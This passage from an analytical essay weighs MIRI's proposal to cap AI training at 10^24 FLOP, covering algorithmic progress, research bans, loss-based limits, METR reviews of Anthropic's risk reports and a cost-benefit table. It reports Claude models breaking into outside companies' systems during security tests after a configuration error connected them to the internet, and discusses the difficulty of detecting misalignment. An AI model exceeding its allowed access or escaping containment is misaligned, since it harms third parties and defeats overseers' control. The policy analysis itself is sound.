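Without limits on research, the cap would have to fall every year to stay equally strict. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP after a decade, which one H100 performs in under five hours. After two decades it would be about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which takes the same chip about a third of a second. Algorithmic progress can therefore push a moderate cap towards zero even without a fat tail or an enormous D.

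### Why MIRI would restrict research too

MIRI expects the halt to last for decades if necessary, so a cap that works for only four years would be of little use. Its proposed agreement therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or training much more efficient, and research that would undermine inspections, such as ways to spread one training run across many small clusters.

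Besides improving steadily, algorithms could jump ahead with little warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach to AI unlike today's might need far less compute from the start.

MIRI thinks restrictions on research can be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview these people and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that training runs above 10^22 FLOP used only approved methods. The research restrictions are still the most troubling part of the plan, and MIRI agrees that restricting research is normally a bad idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance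 but leaves open which research to ban.

Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a discovery. He adds that limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

A limit on training loss would need less adjustment than a limit on FLOP, because it would also account for better algorithms and data, which reduce loss just as extra compute does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies set limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss covers only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write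 code and solve scientific problems. A regulator would also have to trust the developer's measurement.

### Evidence from 2026 on where danger begins

MIRI's willingness to leave existing models in use depends on its 2025 judgement that they "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". Barnett, who works at MIRI, still thought in August 2026 that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous. His definition of catastrophically dangerous includes any model that could substantially help to develop a dangerous one.

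The best outside evidence comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in it would detect a higher risk.

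That supports MIRI's judgement for the moment, but it gives little reason to expect the next generation of models to be safe. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it may rise as soon as their ability does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

Automated research is the more immediate problem for the treaty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that researchers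 at both organisations were unsure how to interpret that evidence.

Security tests have also failed to contain models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during such tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. These incidents were far from catastrophic, and they are clearer evidence of poor containment than of how much compute would make a model catastrophically dangerous.

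If models already in use can substantially speed up AI research, they fall under Barnett's definition of dangerous, and a training cap can't prevent them from being trained. Governments would have to monitor how people use them. The example model treats that danger as a background risk, so it doesn't justify a lower cap.

backslashN worries that if frontier models need no more than 10^26 FLOP, as the news about Anthropic's training runs suggests, small unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than treaty designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and that the strongest ones may have used more. If abilities that seemed to need 5 × 10^26 FLOP need only 10^26 or less, MIRI's limit has a smaller margin of safety than it appeared to.

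### Objections to so low a limit

Regulators do not treat models trained with 10^24 FLOP as especially risky. The EU's threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's limit, and California's is a hundred times higher. These higher thresholds make it hard to win support for the proposal, but they are weak evidence about safety, because lawmakers had to choose thresholds that were politically feasible.

Some readers have objected that the limit of 16 chips is needlessly strict, since a cluster of that size would take about 2,000 years to repeat the largest known training run. MIRI answers that the cluster only has to reach 10^24 FLOP to break the treaty, which would take about 730 days. The objection is still partly right if 10^24 FLOP is far too low a limit.

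*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues against waiting, as others would, until the danger is clearer. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, it argues, and once one exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of others. This is a good argument for acting before the danger is visible, but it gives weaker support for a cap of 10^24 FLOP in particular, because a cap at the present frontier would also stop developers from training anything larger than today's models.

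A related proposal is to pause only briefly and have AI systems work out how to align their successors. MIRI doubts that early systems would be both capable and trustworthy enough to do this. Bostrom's "slow to berth" depends on the opposite assumption, that researchers learn fastest from the most advanced system. Neither side has much evidence, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP would prevent anyone from training the system that could settle the question.

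Critics also fear that a body able to track chips and question researchers could be used for repression. MIRI accepts that the treaty creates some risk of this but thinks the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, because if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before anyone could gain such power.

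Other critics find the treaty too permissive. Because it lets states keep their AI chips, a state that broke it could quickly start a large training run, while destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a run by a decade or more. MIRI says it chose the more permissive version to balance costs and benefits, and admits it may not have found the best balance.

### When 10^24 FLOP would be the best cap

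A cap at 10^24 FLOP is two steps down in the example model. The table gives the loss from catastrophe, D, at which this cap is the best choice. It also converts D into years of consumption under two assumptions about how long each step reduces consumption by 1%.

| | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| D at which 10^24 is exactly the best cap | 434 | 135 |
| Range of D in which 10^24 beats both 10^23 and 10^25 | 111 to 1,111 | 72 to 206 |
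| Loss from extinction, if each step costs 1% for one year | 4.3 years | 1.4 years |
| Loss from extinction, if each step costs 1% for 40 years | 174 years | 54 years |

If the tail is thin and the treaty lasts 40 years, MIRI's limit implies a loss from extinction almost exactly equal to Jones's value of about 180 years of consumption. Somebody could therefore support 10^24 FLOP on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, counting only people now alive. If the tail is fat, the same limit implies a loss less than a third as large as Jones's value.

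Neither column matches MIRI's views well. Its researchers would probably start from a risk well above 10%, given how likely they think catastrophe is. At a risk of 50%, the values of D that make 10^24 the best cap fall to 87 and 27. Anyone who also counts future generations would use a far larger D, and the formula would then give a much lower cap than MIRI's.

With a large D, 10^24 is the best cap only if the risk falls very steeply as the cap is lowered. If D is a million, each step down would have to cut the risk about 800-fold, instead of tenfold as in the thin-tailed version.

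Alternatively, tightening the cap below 10^24 may remove no further risk. Then 10^24 is the best cap for any finite D above 434 with the thin tail or 135 with the fat one, and counting more future generations makes no difference. This assumption is closest to MIRI's own reasoning, but as with the earlier cutoffs, the best cap is simply the level at which risk is assumed to stop falling. MIRI has not measured that level and says it is not tied to its numbers. Its proposed treaty would let a technical body test new models in secure conditions and revise the thresholds, which is the most direct way to find out whether 10^24 is too high or too low.
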